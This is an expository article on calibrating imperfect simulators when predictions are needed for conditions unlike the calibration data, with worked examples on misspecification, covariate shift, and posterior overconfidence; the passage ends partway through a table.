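# Calibrating imperfect simulators for conditions unlike those in the data

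## What calibration, misspecification and covariate shift mean

A simulator is a computer program that imitates a real process, so that people can find out what the process would do without running it. Most simulators contain quantities whose right values nobody knows in advance, such as the time a machine needs for one item. Calibration means choosing those values by comparing the simulator's output with observations of the real process. It needs more care when the predictions are for conditions different from those in which the observations were made.

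Kisamori, Kanagawa and Yamazaki (2020), in *Simulator Calibration under Covariate Shift with Kernels*, describe a factory in this position. One machine assembles a product from tops, bottoms and screws, and a second machine inspects the finished products four at a time. During a trial period the factory mostly handles orders of fewer than 110 products a day. Its engineers calibrate a simulator on the recorded production times and then use it to predict mass production, at 110 products a day and above. At that volume the workers and machines are overloaded and the work slows down, but the simulator has no overload in it. (The "real" factory in the paper is itself a program, which lets its authors know the true answer.)

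### Inputs, parameters and noise

The conditions under which a system runs are its input, x. In the factory, x is the number of products required in a day. The real process, or target system, turns this input into an output R(x), here the total production time. The simulator predicts that output as r(x, θ), where θ stands for one or more parameters. The factory simulator has four: the mean and variance of the processing time at each of the two machines. *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation* (Li and Xiong, 2026) distinguishes inputs from parameters by what people can do in the real system. They can control or measure an input, but they can't control or measure a parameter, so they have to infer it.

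Nobody observes R(x) directly. Each observation contains some noise ε, a random error that averages zero:

Yᵢ = R(Xᵢ) + εᵢ, for i = 1, …, n.

Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, a founding paper of the field, describe calibration as fitting the model to observed data by adjusting its parameters. The commonest measure of fit is least squares, which selects the θ that minimises

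(1/n) Σᵢ (Yᵢ − r(Xᵢ, θ))².

A much cruder simulator than the factory's is r(x, θ) = θx, in which every product takes θ minutes. Suppose that 50 products took 160 minutes on one day and 100 products took 290 minutes on another. With θ = 3, the simulator returns 150 and 300 minutes, so it is off by 10 minutes each time and the squared errors add up to 200. Least squares gives θ = (50 × 160 + 100 × 290) / (50² + 100²) = 2.96, which reduces the sum to 180, the lowest possible. Simulators used in practice rarely allow such a formula. As Kisamori and colleagues point out, the program may solve differential equations numerically or follow if-else rules for many agents, and then the only way to judge a value of θ is to run the program with it.

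Bayesian calibration produces a probability distribution over θ instead of a single value. It starts with a prior, which describes what the modeller believes about θ before seeing the data, and ends with a posterior, which describes what the modeller should believe afterwards. Under Bayes' rule, the posterior is proportional to the prior multiplied by the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data if θ were the true value. If the noise follows a normal distribution with variance σ², the likelihood is proportional to exp(−Σᵢ (Yᵢ − r(Xᵢ, θ))² / 2σ²), so the least-squares value also maximises the likelihood. In the two-day example, with a noise standard deviation of 10 minutes and a prior that favours no value over another, the posterior density is about 90 percent of its peak at θ = 3 and roughly one eighty-millionth of its peak at θ = 3.5. The peak is at θ = 2.96. These numbers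 depend on the assumption that some value of θ makes the simulator right. Kelly, Warne and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, observe that practitioners often make this assumption even though they know the simulation differs from reality.

### Misspecification

A simulator is misspecified if no value of θ gives r(x, θ) = R(x) at every input x. Suppose a factory needs 3 minutes per product for orders of fewer than 110 products and 4 minutes per product for orders of 110 or more. The simulator r(x, θ) = θx is exactly right for the smaller orders at θ = 3 and for the larger ones at θ = 4, but no single value is right for both. The discrepancy is the difference R(x) − r(x, θ) as a function of x. At θ = 3, it is zero for an order of 100 products and 120 minutes for an order of 120.

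The words "at every input" are needed because a misspecified simulator can fit all the data in hand. An engineer who had records only of small orders would see nothing wrong with θ = 3. Other cases are easier to spot. In an example from *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), a guide to methods that infer parameters by running a simulator many times, a gust of wind carries a thrown ball further than any simulated throw. The simulator does not include wind, and no setting reproduces the observed distance. In a companion example, the simulator is adequate but the prior is wrong, because it excludes the downward angle at which somebody actually threw the ball.

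Kisamori and colleagues argue that a simulator is misspecified because it has finitely many parameters and so cannot capture every aspect of the target system. This doesn't prove the point by itself, since a straight line has two parameters and describes a truly linear process perfectly. A stronger reason to expect misspecification is that modellers leave things out. Goldstein, Vernon and Cumming (2025), in *Systematic structural discrepancy assessment for computer models*, list features too complicated to include, features that nobody knew to include, mismatches between the scale of the model and the scale of the system, and approximations in solving the equations. Better programming can reduce the error from these approximations but can't add features that nobody knew about.

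Much of the literature uses a stricter definition, which compares whole probability distributions of data and so also counts wrong assumptions about the noise as misspecification. Realistic simulators are always misspecified to some degree by that standard, according to *Mitigating Model Misspecification in Simulation-Based Inference for Galaxy Clustering* (2025). The practical question is then how misspecified a simulator is. In *Introduction and Problem Formulation*, the opening chapter of their textbook on covariate shift, Sugiyama and Kawanabe (2012) set aside hopelessly wrong models, such as a straight line through a wildly fluctuating curve, and concentrate on approximately correct ones. Most simulators that people calibrate are approximately correct in this sense.

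### Covariate shift and a changed relation

Let q0(x) be the distribution of the training inputs, the conditions under which the calibration data arose, and q1(x) the distribution of the test inputs, the conditions to be predicted. Covariate shift ("covariate" is a statistician's word for an input) means that q1 differs from q0 while the relation between input and output stays the same. An order of 120 products takes as long in the trial period as in mass production, apart from noise. Such orders were merely rare before and are common now. The user wants a small prediction error under the new conditions,

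∫ (R(x) − r(x, θ))² q1(x) dx,

but has data drawn from q0.

In *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues (2009) use "dataset shift" for any change in the joint distribution of inputs and outputs. Covariate shift is a special case. Amos Storkey's chapter in that volume gives the example of forecasting lung cancer five years ahead from a person's recent smoking habits. A public smoking ban changes how many people smoke heavily, but it may not change the risk for a person with given habits. If it doesn't, only the distribution of inputs has changed, which is covariate shift.

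The relation between x and the output can instead change, so that the same x now leads to a different output on average. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) call this concept shift in *When Shift Happens*. Whether an analyst faces covariate shift or concept shift depends partly on which quantities the analyst has counted as inputs.

Suppose a machine needs 2 minutes per item when the workshop is quiet and 3.5 minutes when it is busy. During the trial, 90 percent of jobs arrive at quiet times, but in full production only 20 percent do. If x consists of the size of the job and the load on the workshop, a job of 10 items takes 20 minutes when the workshop is quiet and 35 when it is busy, both in the trial and in production. Only the mix of conditions changes, so this is covariate shift. If x is the size of the job alone, a job of 10 items takes 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 35 = 21.5 minutes on average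 during the trial and 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 35 = 32 minutes in production. An analyst who sees only job sizes would conclude that the relation between size and time had changed, although the machine is the same.

The general rule behind the arithmetic is short. If u is a quantity missing from the inputs, then

average output at x = Σᵤ (average output at x and u) × P(u | x),

where P(u | x) is the share of cases with input x in which the missing quantity equals u. The first factor can stay fixed while the second moves. Reddy and colleagues study the case in which the missing variable influences both the input and the output. The relation given that variable is then stable across environments, but this stability does not show in the recorded data, because nobody recorded the variable.

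Widmer and Kubat described the same difficulty decades earlier in *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*, for a system that learned to move work between computers in a cluster. Whether a computer was overloaded depended on how often its work used the disk and how much processing and memory each task required. The system had access only to queue lengths, and the same lengths meant something different when the kind of work changed. Even Storkey's smoking example depends on what x includes. He sets passive smoking aside for simplicity, but a ban would reduce it, so if x covers only a person's own habits, the risk at a given x could fall.

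How often the relation between inputs and outputs changes seems to depend on the kind of data. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) describes shifts in the inputs as the prevalent kind in computer vision, where people label the same picture consistently, and changes in the relation as prevalent in tabular data, where variables are often missing. Production logs are more like tabular data. In the factory of Kisamori and colleagues, the daily order size determines the load, so the slowdown at 110 products is part of R(x) and "covariate shift" is the correct term. The term would be wrong for a plant where overload came from staff absences that the simulator did not take as an input.

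### Interpolation and extrapolation

Adding load to the inputs turns a changed relation into covariate shift, but it does not supply data on busy days if the trial had none. Covariate shift can require either interpolation, when the new inputs lie among the old ones but occur with different frequencies, or extrapolation, when they lie outside the range of the calibration data. The factory is a mixed case, since a few of its trial orders reach 110 products or more.

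The boundary is harder to see with several inputs. Records may include hot days and humid days but no day that was both, so a hot and humid day is new even though its temperature and humidity have each been observed before. O'Hagan (2014), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, counts predictions of reality as extrapolation if they fall outside either the range or the context of the observations. For example, a machine moved to another building may run at speeds already observed but in conditions that no observation covers.

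### Physical and tuning parameters

What a user can learn from calibration also depends on what θ stands for. A physical parameter has a true value in the world, independent of the simulator. Li and Xiong's climate examples include climate sensitivity, which measures how strongly the planet warms in response to added greenhouse gases, and the rate at which the deep ocean takes up heat. A tuning parameter exists only to improve the fit and has no true value. An example is a factor that multiplies every simulated production time by 1.1 because the simulated times tend to be too low. Climate scientists, however, use "tuning" for calibration in general, including the adjustment of physical parameters.

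A physical parameter can have a true value even when the simulator is misspecified. O'Hagan's example is a machine that converts effort x into work. The simulator is r(x, β) = βx, where β is the rate of conversion, and the true rate is 0.65. The machine loses some work to friction, so its real output is R(x) = 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x). At an effort of 4, the simulator with the true rate returns 2.6 units of work, but the machine delivers about 2.17. The rate of 0.65 is still a property of the machine, because it is the slope of the real curve at zero effort, where losses vanish.

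Such a definition is not always easy to find. O'Hagan's second example is an object in a hot medium that first warms and then cools as the medium cools. The initial heating rate has a clear meaning in reality. The other parameter controls an exponential cooling, but the real cooling is not exponential, so he has to define the parameter's true value by the slope of the logarithm of the temperature at a chosen point on the curve. Another modeller could reasonably choose a different point and get a different "true" value. For many parameters in large simulators, the distinction between physical and tuning probably depends on how well anyone can say what the number would mean if the simulator did not exist.

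The distinction matters for new conditions because a property of the world may carry over to them. If β really is the machine's rate of conversion, it will still be the rate at efforts nobody has tried. There is no such reason to expect a correction factor that made last year's output look right to work under new conditions. O'Hagan gives this as one motive for learning physical parameters, because they should serve extrapolation better than tuning does.

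### Why new conditions are the normal case

In simulation, a difference between q0 and q1 often follows from the purpose of the work, whereas in much of statistics it is an accident, the result of a poor sample or a changing population. The factory's managers need a simulator because they have not yet run mass production. If they had already run it for a year, they could look up how long large orders take. Kisamori and colleagues therefore call covariate shift ubiquitous in applications of simulation, and add that the literature on calibration had rarely discussed it.

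Their other example is climate simulation, in which x is a point in time and R(x) is the global temperature. All the calibration data then lie in the past and all the predictions in the future, so q0 and q1 do not overlap. Treating x as the level of greenhouse gases leaves some overlap, but a forecast for a level that no instrument has yet recorded is still extrapolation. Engineers also choose to extrapolate. Li and Xiong calibrate a model of the multilayer mirrors used in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest computer chips, to predict how the mirrors respond at temperatures far above those in the calibration data.

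## Why the best-fitting parameter depends on the inputs

Covariate shift causes no lasting error if some value of θ makes the simulator correct. Engineers could calibrate such a simulator mostly on small orders and use it for large ones. Covariate shift becomes a problem when the simulator is also misspecified, because the best-fitting θ then depends on the mix of inputs. A short calculation with the expected squared error shows why.

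### The parts of the expected error

Take any distribution q of inputs X. If the noise ε averages zero at every input and has variance σ², the expected squared error is

E(θ, q) = σ² + ∫ (R(x) − r(x, θ))² q(x) dx.

The prediction error Y − r(X, θ) is the sum of the noise ε and the discrepancy R(X) − r(X, θ). Squaring this sum gives the two terms above and a cross term, 2ε(R(X) − r(X, θ)). The cross term averages to zero because the noise has mean zero at every input.

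Let D(θ, q) stand for the integral, which is the mean squared discrepancy under q, and let θ(q) be the best-fitting parameter, the value of θ that minimises it. Adding and subtracting D(θ(q), q) gives

E(θ, q) = σ² + D(θ(q), q) + [D(θ, q) − D(θ(q), q)].

The noise σ² would remain even if the simulator were perfect. D(θ(q), q) is the misfit that no θ can remove, and only changing the simulator can reduce it. The bracket is the extra misfit from using θ instead of θ(q). It is never negative, and it is the only part that calibration can affect.

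With plenty of data from the training inputs q0, calibration gives a value close to θ(q0). The predictions are for q1, where the best value is θ(q1). The harm from the shift that remains even with more data from q0 is therefore the excess D(θ(q0), q1) − D(θ(q1), q1).

### When some value of θ is correct

Suppose a value θ* gives r(x, θ*) = R(x) at every input x. Then D(θ*, q) is an integral of zeros, so it equals zero for every distribution of inputs q. Since D is an average of squares, it can't be negative. So θ* minimises D under all distributions of inputs, including q0 and q1, and a calibration that finds θ* has no excess under any of them.

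The calibration finds θ* only if every other value of θ gives a different output at inputs that have positive probability under q0. Suppose that a factory takes 20 + 3x minutes to make x products, that the simulator is r(x, θ) = a + bx with θ = (a, b), and that every order in the trial was for exactly 100 products. The true line and the line with a = 120 and b = 2 both give 320 minutes at x = 100, so they fit the data equally well. For an order of 120 products, however, the true time is 380 minutes and the other line predicts 360. A correct simulator can therefore fail under new conditions if the training inputs varied too little.

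In *Lecture 3*, a set of course slides on covariate shift, Feng and Tian (2024) prove the same result for calibration by maximum likelihood. At each input, the true distribution of outputs has an average log-likelihood at least as high as that of any other distribution, because the gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, which is never negative. Because this holds at every input, it also holds on average over any mix of inputs. Their identification condition is that the training error must curve upwards around θ*. If the error is nearly flat there, values far from θ* fit the data almost as well, and θ* is hard to estimate from a finite sample.

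### When no value of θ is correct

The proof needs a value of θ at which the discrepancy vanishes at every input, and a misspecified simulator has none. Changing θ to reduce the error at some inputs then usually increases it at others, and q determines how much each input counts. At the minimum, unless it lies at the edge of the permitted values, the derivative of D with respect to each parameter is zero:

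∫ (R(x) − r(x, θ)) (∂r(x, θ)/∂θ) q(x) dx = 0.

If the simulator is correct at θ*, the first factor is zero at every x, so the equation holds for any q. If the simulator is misspecified, the equation holds because positive contributions at some inputs cancel negative ones at others. Changing q changes the sizes of these contributions, so they generally no longer cancel.

In the simplified factory, which needs 3 minutes per product for small orders and 4 for large ones, the best-fitting θ depends on the share of large orders. Suppose all orders are for either 100 or 120 products, and let p be the share for 120. The best-fitting θ in r(x, θ) = θx is then a weighted average of 3 and 4, with weights (1 − p) × 100² and p × 120². θ is 3.14 if a tenth of the orders are large and 3.93 if nine tenths are. Engineers who use 3.14 for mass production predict 377 minutes for an order of 120 products that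 actually takes 480. With 3.93, they would predict 471.

With enough data that identify the best-fitting parameter, misspecification and shift combine as follows.

| | Same inputs in training and use | Different inputs in use |
|---|---|---|
| **Some θ is correct** | Calibration approaches θ*; only noise remains | Calibration approaches the same θ*; only noise remains |
| **No θ is correct** | Calibration approaches the best θ for these inputs; noise and misfit remain | Calibration approaches the best θ for the old inputs; noise, misfit and usually an excess remain |

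A misspecified simulator can still have the same best θ for every input. Suppose that a factory needs 3 minutes per product but the software accepts only values of 4 minutes or more. Then θ = 4 is wrong, but it is the best permitted value for every order, so changing the mix of orders doesn't change the best θ. Wen, Yu and Greiner (2014) call this property pointwise domination in *Robust Learning under Uncertain Test Distributions*. They believe it almost never holds on real data, although every correct model has it.

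### A straight line fitted to a cubic curve

The standard example comes from Hidetoshi Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). The target system is R(x) = −x + x³, and the simulator is a straight line, r(x, θ) = a + bx. The inputs are normally distributed, but their mean and spread differ between training and use.

Under any distribution of inputs, the slope of the best line is the covariance of X and R(X) divided by the variance of X. If X is normal with mean μ and variance s², a result known as Stein's identity makes this covariance equal to s² times the average of the derivative R′(X). The best slope is therefore the average slope of the curve over the inputs:

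b = average of (−1 + 3X²) = −1 + 3(μ² + s²).

The best line also passes through the average output at the average input. The average of X³ is μ³ + 3μs², so the intercept is a = −2μ³.

In *Correcting Sample Selection Bias by Unlabeled Data*, Huang, Smola and colleagues reuse the example with training inputs that have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, and test inputs that have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3. The best line is then −0.25 + 0.5x for the training inputs and −0.73x for the test inputs. The slopes have opposite signs because the curve falls between about −0.58 and 0.58 and rises outside that interval. About 45 percent of the training inputs lie where it rises, compared with 5 percent of the test inputs. Anyone who used the training line to decide whether to raise or lower a test input would usually move it in the wrong direction.

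The cost follows from the decomposition. For a simulator that is linear in its parameters, the excess is simply the mean squared difference between the two lines. On the test inputs the lines differ by −0.25 + 1.23x, so the excess is 0.25² + 1.23² × 0.09 = 0.199. The misfit of the best line for any normal inputs is 18μ²s⁴ + 6s⁶, which is 0.0044 for the test inputs and 0.375 for the training inputs. These are the mean squared errors, apart from noise:

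| | On training inputs | On test inputs |
|---|---|---|
| **Training line, −0.25 + 0.5x** | 0.375 | 0.203 |
| **Test line, −0.73x** | 0.886 | 0.0044 |

On the test inputs, the training line's error is about 46 times the best line's. Including the noise, which has a variance of 0.09, lowers the ratio to about 3, because most of the best line's error is then noise.

The training line's error falls by almost half from the training inputs to the test inputs, because the curve is straighter near zero. A user who checked only whether the error rose after conditions changed would not suspect a problem. Comparing the two lines on the training data would also mislead the user, because the line that is far better on the test inputs has more than twice the training line's error on the training inputs.

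Huang and colleagues drew 100 training points and 100 test points and found that the line fitted to the training points predicted the test data very poorly. These predictions required little extrapolation, because most test inputs lie between −0.6 and 0.6, a range the training inputs largely cover.

Kisamori and colleagues use the same example but give 0.5 and 0.3 as variances instead of standard deviations. The training line then becomes −0.25 + 1.25x and the test line −0.1x. The slope still changes sign, but the contrast is weaker because the test inputs now spread over more of the curve and no straight line fits them well. The training line's mean squared error on test inputs is 0.771, about 5 times the best line's 0.162.

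### Bias and variance under shift

The excess in this example is a bias: the calibration approaches the wrong line for the new inputs. Even a correct simulator has another source of error, variance, because the estimated θ differs from one finite set of data to the next. Shift changes the size of this error too. For a straight line that least squares fits to n observations, the variance of the fitted value at x is

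σ² [1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σᵢ (Xᵢ − x̄)²],

where x̄ is the average training input. The uncertainty is smallest at x̄ and grows with the square of the distance from it, since a small error in the slope matters more further out. Let the training inputs have mean μ₀ and variance s₀², and the test inputs mean μ₁ and variance s₁². Averaged over the test inputs, the variance for large n is

(σ²/n) [1 + ((μ₁ − μ₀)² + s₁²) / s₀²].

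Without shift, the bracket equals 2, the number of parameters. With the inputs that Huang and colleagues use, it is 2.36. If the target system really were a straight line, with 100 observations and a noise standard deviation of 0.3, the shift would raise the variance from 0.0018 to 0.0021. The excess from misspecification in the cubic example is more than 600 times as large as this increase, and it does not depend on n.

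The variance can be a serious problem when the test inputs are far from the training inputs. If the test mean were 3 instead of 0, the bracket would be 26.4, and the calibration would need about 13 times as many observations to reach the precision it has without shift. Shift can also reduce the variance. If the test inputs had the same mean as the training inputs but kept their smaller spread, the bracket would be 1.36.

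Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, extend this to a wide class of correct models. Once the sample is large enough, the excess error of ordinary maximum likelihood is of the order

Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) / n,

where I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices under the training and test inputs. A Fisher information matrix measures how precisely observations at such inputs determine the parameters, and Tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. For a straight line with normal noise of known variance, the trace is exactly the bracket above. Ge and colleagues also prove that no other method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. A user with a correct model therefore has little to gain from correcting for the shift. The proof does not cover misspecified models, for which they find that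 ordinary maximum likelihood is no longer the best choice and that weighting the observations towards the test inputs is optimal in some cases.

Few simulators are exactly correct, so the size of the bias relative to the variance matters. Suppose the cubic term in the example is weaker, so that R(x) = −x + cx³. The difference between the two best lines shrinks in proportion to c, and the excess becomes 0.199c². With 100 observations, the excess equals the variance of 0.0021 when c is about 0.10. With 10,000 observations, the variance is a hundredth of that, and the two are equal when c is about 0.01. A departure from the straight line that hardly matters in a small study can therefore be the main source of avoidable error in a large one. According to the abstract of Shimodaira's paper, ordinary likelihood is optimal for a correct model and full weighting is optimal for a misspecified one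 in the limit of large samples, while the best choice for moderate samples lies in between.

One criticism of weighting methods is that a more flexible model could fix the misspecification instead. Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008), in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*, reply that very complex models have a huge variance. The critics are right in the cubic example, where a polynomial with terms up to x³ is a correct simulator with four parameters. By the large-sample formula, its error on the test inputs with 100 observations is about 0.0035, slightly less than that of the best possible straight line. The trace is 3.9, about the same as the 4 it would be without shift.

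The reply is stronger when the new inputs are further from the training inputs. With a test mean of 2, the trace would be about 168 for the cubic polynomial and 10 for the straight line. If the target system were in fact a straight line, the two unnecessary terms would make the error about 16 times as large. Sugiyama and colleagues therefore recommend a model that is complex enough but not too complex. They add that the usual way of choosing a model, by testing candidates on withheld training data, is biased under shift because it measures the error under q0.

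Flexibility is also harder to add to a simulator than to a polynomial. Ge and colleagues justify assuming a correct model on the grounds that modern machine learning models have so many parameters that they can approximate almost any relation. That argument hardly applies to a factory simulator with four parameters. For such a simulator to represent overload, somebody has to know that overload happens and program it, and the data must include enough busy days to calibrate the new part.

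### How much a given misspecification matters

A change of inputs does not always make a misspecified simulator much less accurate. Wen and colleagues illustrate this with straight lines fitted over the interval from −1.5 to 2.5. In one case the truth is a strongly curved cubic. No line fits it over the whole interval, but a different line fits reasonably well between −0.5 and 0.5, so a user whose new inputs all lie there could gain a lot from recalibration. In another case the truth is a gentle curve, and the best line is always within a small distance ε of it. The mean squared discrepancy of that line is then at most ε² for any new inputs within the interval, so recalibration can't reduce it by more than ε². They also consider a truth that is straight except at a single point, which might represent a cancer patient whose tumour disappeared on its own. Such a point matters only if the new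 conditions consist largely of such cases.

An analyst can detect misspecification by checking whether the best fit depends on the inputs. Wen and colleagues credit this idea to the econometrician Halbert White, who published a test based on it in 1981. The analyst fits the model twice, once with equal weights on all observations and once with different fixed weights, which amounts to an artificial covariate shift. If the model is correct, both fits approach the same θ as the data accumulate, so a difference too large to be noise is evidence that the model is wrong.

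White's test checks whether a model is wrong at all, and nearly all models are. Wen and colleagues test whether a model is wrong in a way that plausible shifts would reveal. In their game, one player chooses θ and an opponent then reweights the data, within limits, to make the error as large as possible. They compare the worst-case error of the ordinary, unweighted fit with that of the fit chosen to minimize worst-case error. If one θ were best under every permitted reweighting, the ordinary fit would, under mild conditions, also be best under all of them, and the two worst-case errors would be equal. A clear gap between them therefore shows that no such θ exists.

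They tried this on 500 points spread evenly between −1.5 and 2, fitting a straight line each time. When the truth was the line x + 1, the two worst errors were very close however finely the opponent could target particular inputs. When the truth was the cubic x³ − x + 1, there was a noticeable gap between them even for an opponent of moderate power. On real data, linear models showed a significant gap for liver-disorder records and for car fuel consumption, where the training and test data came from different cities. They found no significant gap for the other data, which included survival times of 1,523 cancer patients. With more flexible models, the gaps for the liver and car data were no longer significant.

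The result depends on how much freedom the analyst gives the opponent. Wen and colleagues report that a very weak opponent reveals no flaw in the model on any of their datasets, while a very strong one reveals a flaw on all of them. The analyst has to use knowledge of the application to decide which shifts are plausible.

Reweighting also cannot supply data for unrecorded conditions. If the simplified factory has records only of small orders, every reweighting gives θ = 3, apart from noise, and neither White's test nor the game detects a problem.

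## Why more data does not correct the fit

The excess error of a misspecified simulator under new conditions does not shrink as calibration data accumulate. In a Bayesian calibration, the width of the posterior does not reveal this error, because the posterior keeps narrowing as it would for a correct simulator. It narrows around θ(q0), the best-fitting parameter for the training inputs, so the predicted uncertainty for new conditions shrinks even though the predictions do not become more accurate.

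### Where the posterior settles

Bayes' rule compares values of θ only with each other. Suppose that the noise is normal with known variance σ² and that there are n observations. Apart from the prior and random fluctuation, the logarithm of the posterior odds of θₐ against θᵦ is

n [D(θᵦ, q0) − D(θₐ, q0)] / (2σ²),

where D is the mean squared discrepancy. Any misfit that the two values share cancels out. The odds in favour of the better value therefore grow exponentially with n, even if both values are bad.

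In the simplified factory, if a tenth of the orders are for 120 products and the rest for 100, D is 1,440 at θ = 3 and about 1,241 at the best-fitting value of 3.14. With a noise standard deviation of 10 minutes, each order multiplies the odds in favour of 3.14 by about 2.7 on average. After ten orders, the odds are typically about 20,000 to 1, even though θ = 3 is exactly right for nine orders in ten and 3.14 is right for none. If an analyst estimates the noise from the residuals, the misfit is counted as noise and the odds grow more slowly, but they still grow.

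Because σ² is in the denominator, the posterior narrows faster when the data are precise. *Parameter uncertainties for imperfect surrogate models in the low-noise regime* (Swinburne, 2024) studies approximations that need little computation and stand in for nearly noiseless calculations, such as simulations of atoms. In this setting, misspecification is the main source of uncertainty. The standard formulas ignore it, and the parameter uncertainties they give vanish as the amount of data grows.

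The general result is a version of the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. For a correct model, this theorem justifies treating a 95 percent credible interval, which holds 95 percent of the posterior probability, as an interval that would contain the true parameter in about 95 percent of repeated experiments. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, extended the theorem to wrong models. Under regularity conditions, the posterior approaches a normal distribution with

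mean θ̂ and variance V⁻¹/n.

Here θ̂ is the maximum likelihood estimate, θ* is the parameter value that minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the truth and the model, and V is the curvature of that divergence at θ*. For a simulator with normal noise of fixed variance, θ* is θ(q0). From one experiment to the next, θ̂ varies around θ* with variance V⁻¹KV⁻¹/n, where K is the variance of the derivative of one observation's log-likelihood. K equals V in a correct model, so the posterior has the right width, but the two generally differ in a wrong model.

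Kleijn and van der Vaart illustrate this with a model that assumes a standard deviation of 1 for data whose real standard deviation is σ. If σ is 3, a 95 percent credible interval for the mean contains the true mean in only about 49 percent of experiments. If σ is 0.5, it contains the true mean in more than 99.9 percent. In *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors*, Brunel (2026) proves a version of the theorem that replaces the usual smoothness conditions with concavity of the log-likelihood and the log-prior. A simulator that is linear in θ, with normal noise of known variance, has a concave log-likelihood.

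Statisticians can correct the width of a posterior distribution. In *Location-Scale Calibration for Generalized Posteriors*, Tamano and Tomo (2025) shift and rescale posterior draws so that their spread matches the real sampling variation of the estimate. In large samples, the corrected intervals cover the best-fitting value at the stated rate. This guarantee does not apply if an engineer wants a physical constant, or the value that would predict best under new conditions.

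### A machine with friction

The difference between these targets is large even in O'Hagan's simple machine. Its real output at effort x is R(x) = 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x), and the simulator r(x, θ) = θx leaves out the friction. O'Hagan fitted θ to samples of different sizes, spread evenly over three ranges of effort. These are the estimates, with posterior standard deviations in brackets:

| Observations | Efforts 0.1 to 2 | Efforts 0.1 to 4 | Efforts 2 to 6 |
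|---|---|---|---|
| **11** | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| **31** | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| **91** | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| **Unlimited** | 0.605 (0) | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

The simulator is exact at effort x if θ = R(x)/x = 0.65 / (1 + 0.05x). This value is 0.59 at effort 2, 0.54 at effort 4 and 0.50 at effort 6. Least squares averages these values with weights proportional to x², so the largest efforts count most. The physical rate of 0.65 is exact only in the limit of zero effort, where the weight is zero. Therefore, no range of positive efforts can give 0.65, however many observations the engineer collects.

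As the number of observations grows, the estimate hardly moves while the posterior shrinks around it, so the true rate lies more posterior standard deviations from the estimate. In O'Hagan's words, "With more data we become more sure of these wrong values." For efforts from 0.1 to 4, the distance is 3.0 standard deviations with 11 observations, 4.7 with 31 and 6.6 with 91. For efforts from 2 to 6, it grows from 5 standard deviations to about 17.

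With 31 observations at efforts up to 2, the estimate is 0.656, which almost exactly matches the true rate of 0.65 by luck. The estimates in that column approach 0.605 as the number of observations grows. With 91 observations, the posterior is still wide enough to include 0.65, but with about 180 the true rate would typically lie three standard deviations away.

The engineer would have trouble seeing any of this in the data. The widths in the table imply a noise standard deviation of roughly 0.25, while the line with θ = 0.565 stays within 0.1 of the real output at all efforts from 0.1 to 4. Correcting the posterior's width would not help either. If the efforts were drawn at random from this range, the correction would widen the posterior by only about 2 percent, because the misfit is small compared with the noise. The posterior describes the best-fitting value nearly accurately, and 0.65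 is still more than six standard deviations away.

In a test with a larger misfit, Li and Xiong found that more data did not improve the parameter estimate. The true parameter was 2.5, and calibration could choose any value from 1.5 to 3.5. They repeated the experiment 50 times at each sample size, using a method that seeks the value that fits best over the range of the data. The root mean squared error in the parameter was 0.79 with 11 observations and 0.80 with 61. The errors varied less between repetitions with the larger sample, so the estimates were grouped more closely around a value about 0.8 away from the truth.

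### The true parameter can predict worse

An engineer who wants to predict the machine's output at an effort of 6 may not care about the physical rate. The real output there is 3.00. The large-sample fits and the true rate give these predictions:

| Value of θ | Prediction at effort 6 | Error |
|---|---|---|
| **0.605**, fitted on 0.1 to 2 | 3.63 | 0.63 |
| **0.565**, fitted on 0.1 to 4 | 3.39 | 0.39 |
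| **0.529**, fitted on 2 to 6 | 3.17 | 0.17 |
| **0.65**, the true rate | 3.90 | 0.90 |

At an effort of 6, the true conversion rate of 0.65 gives the worst prediction. The fitted values are lower than 0.65 because they include some of the effect of friction. Friction matters more at high efforts, so a correct prediction at 6 needs a still lower value, 0.50. With more data from efforts of 0.1 to 4, the posterior therefore puts less probability on both 0.65 and 0.50. With 91 observations, the 95 percent interval for the output at 6 runs from 3.28 to 3.57.

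This qualifies the argument that physical parameters should carry over to new conditions. The rate of conversion does carry over, but the simulator's error at that rate grows from 0.43 at an effort of 4 to 0.90 at 6. Using the true rate while ignoring friction removes the error in the rate that compensated for the missing friction, but leaves the error caused by the missing friction itself. O'Hagan therefore wants prior knowledge about the discrepancy outside the data as well as a good estimate of the parameter. His analysis of the machine with a discrepancy term is part of that separate remedy.

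The ranking can also reverse. Suppose the engineer has data from efforts of 2 to 6 and wants the output at an effort of 0.5, where the real output is 0.317. The simulator predicts 0.325 with the true rate and only 0.26 with the fitted value. There is little friction at low efforts, so the simulator is nearly correct at the true rate. The true value is the better choice for extrapolating towards conditions in which the neglected process hardly matters, though in this machine it is the worse choice for extrapolating towards higher efforts.

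### Predicting a peak from the rise

The machine's errors at an effort of 6 are moderate because both curves are simple and the new input is close to the old ones. O'Hagan's second example, the object that first warms and then cools in a hot medium, has much larger errors. Its real temperature at time t is 10t(1 + t²/10)^(−1.5), and the simulator is θ₁t exp(−θ₂t). Here θ₁ is the initial heating rate and θ₂ controls the cooling. He fitted both parameters to 91 observations from each of three periods and used them to calculate the peak:

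| Period observed | Peak temperature | Time of peak | Initial heating rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.1 to 1** | 19.42 (1.55) | 5.00 (0.47) | 10.57 (0.11) |
| **0.2 to 2** | 14.75 (0.38) | 3.61 (0.13) | 11.11 (0.13) |
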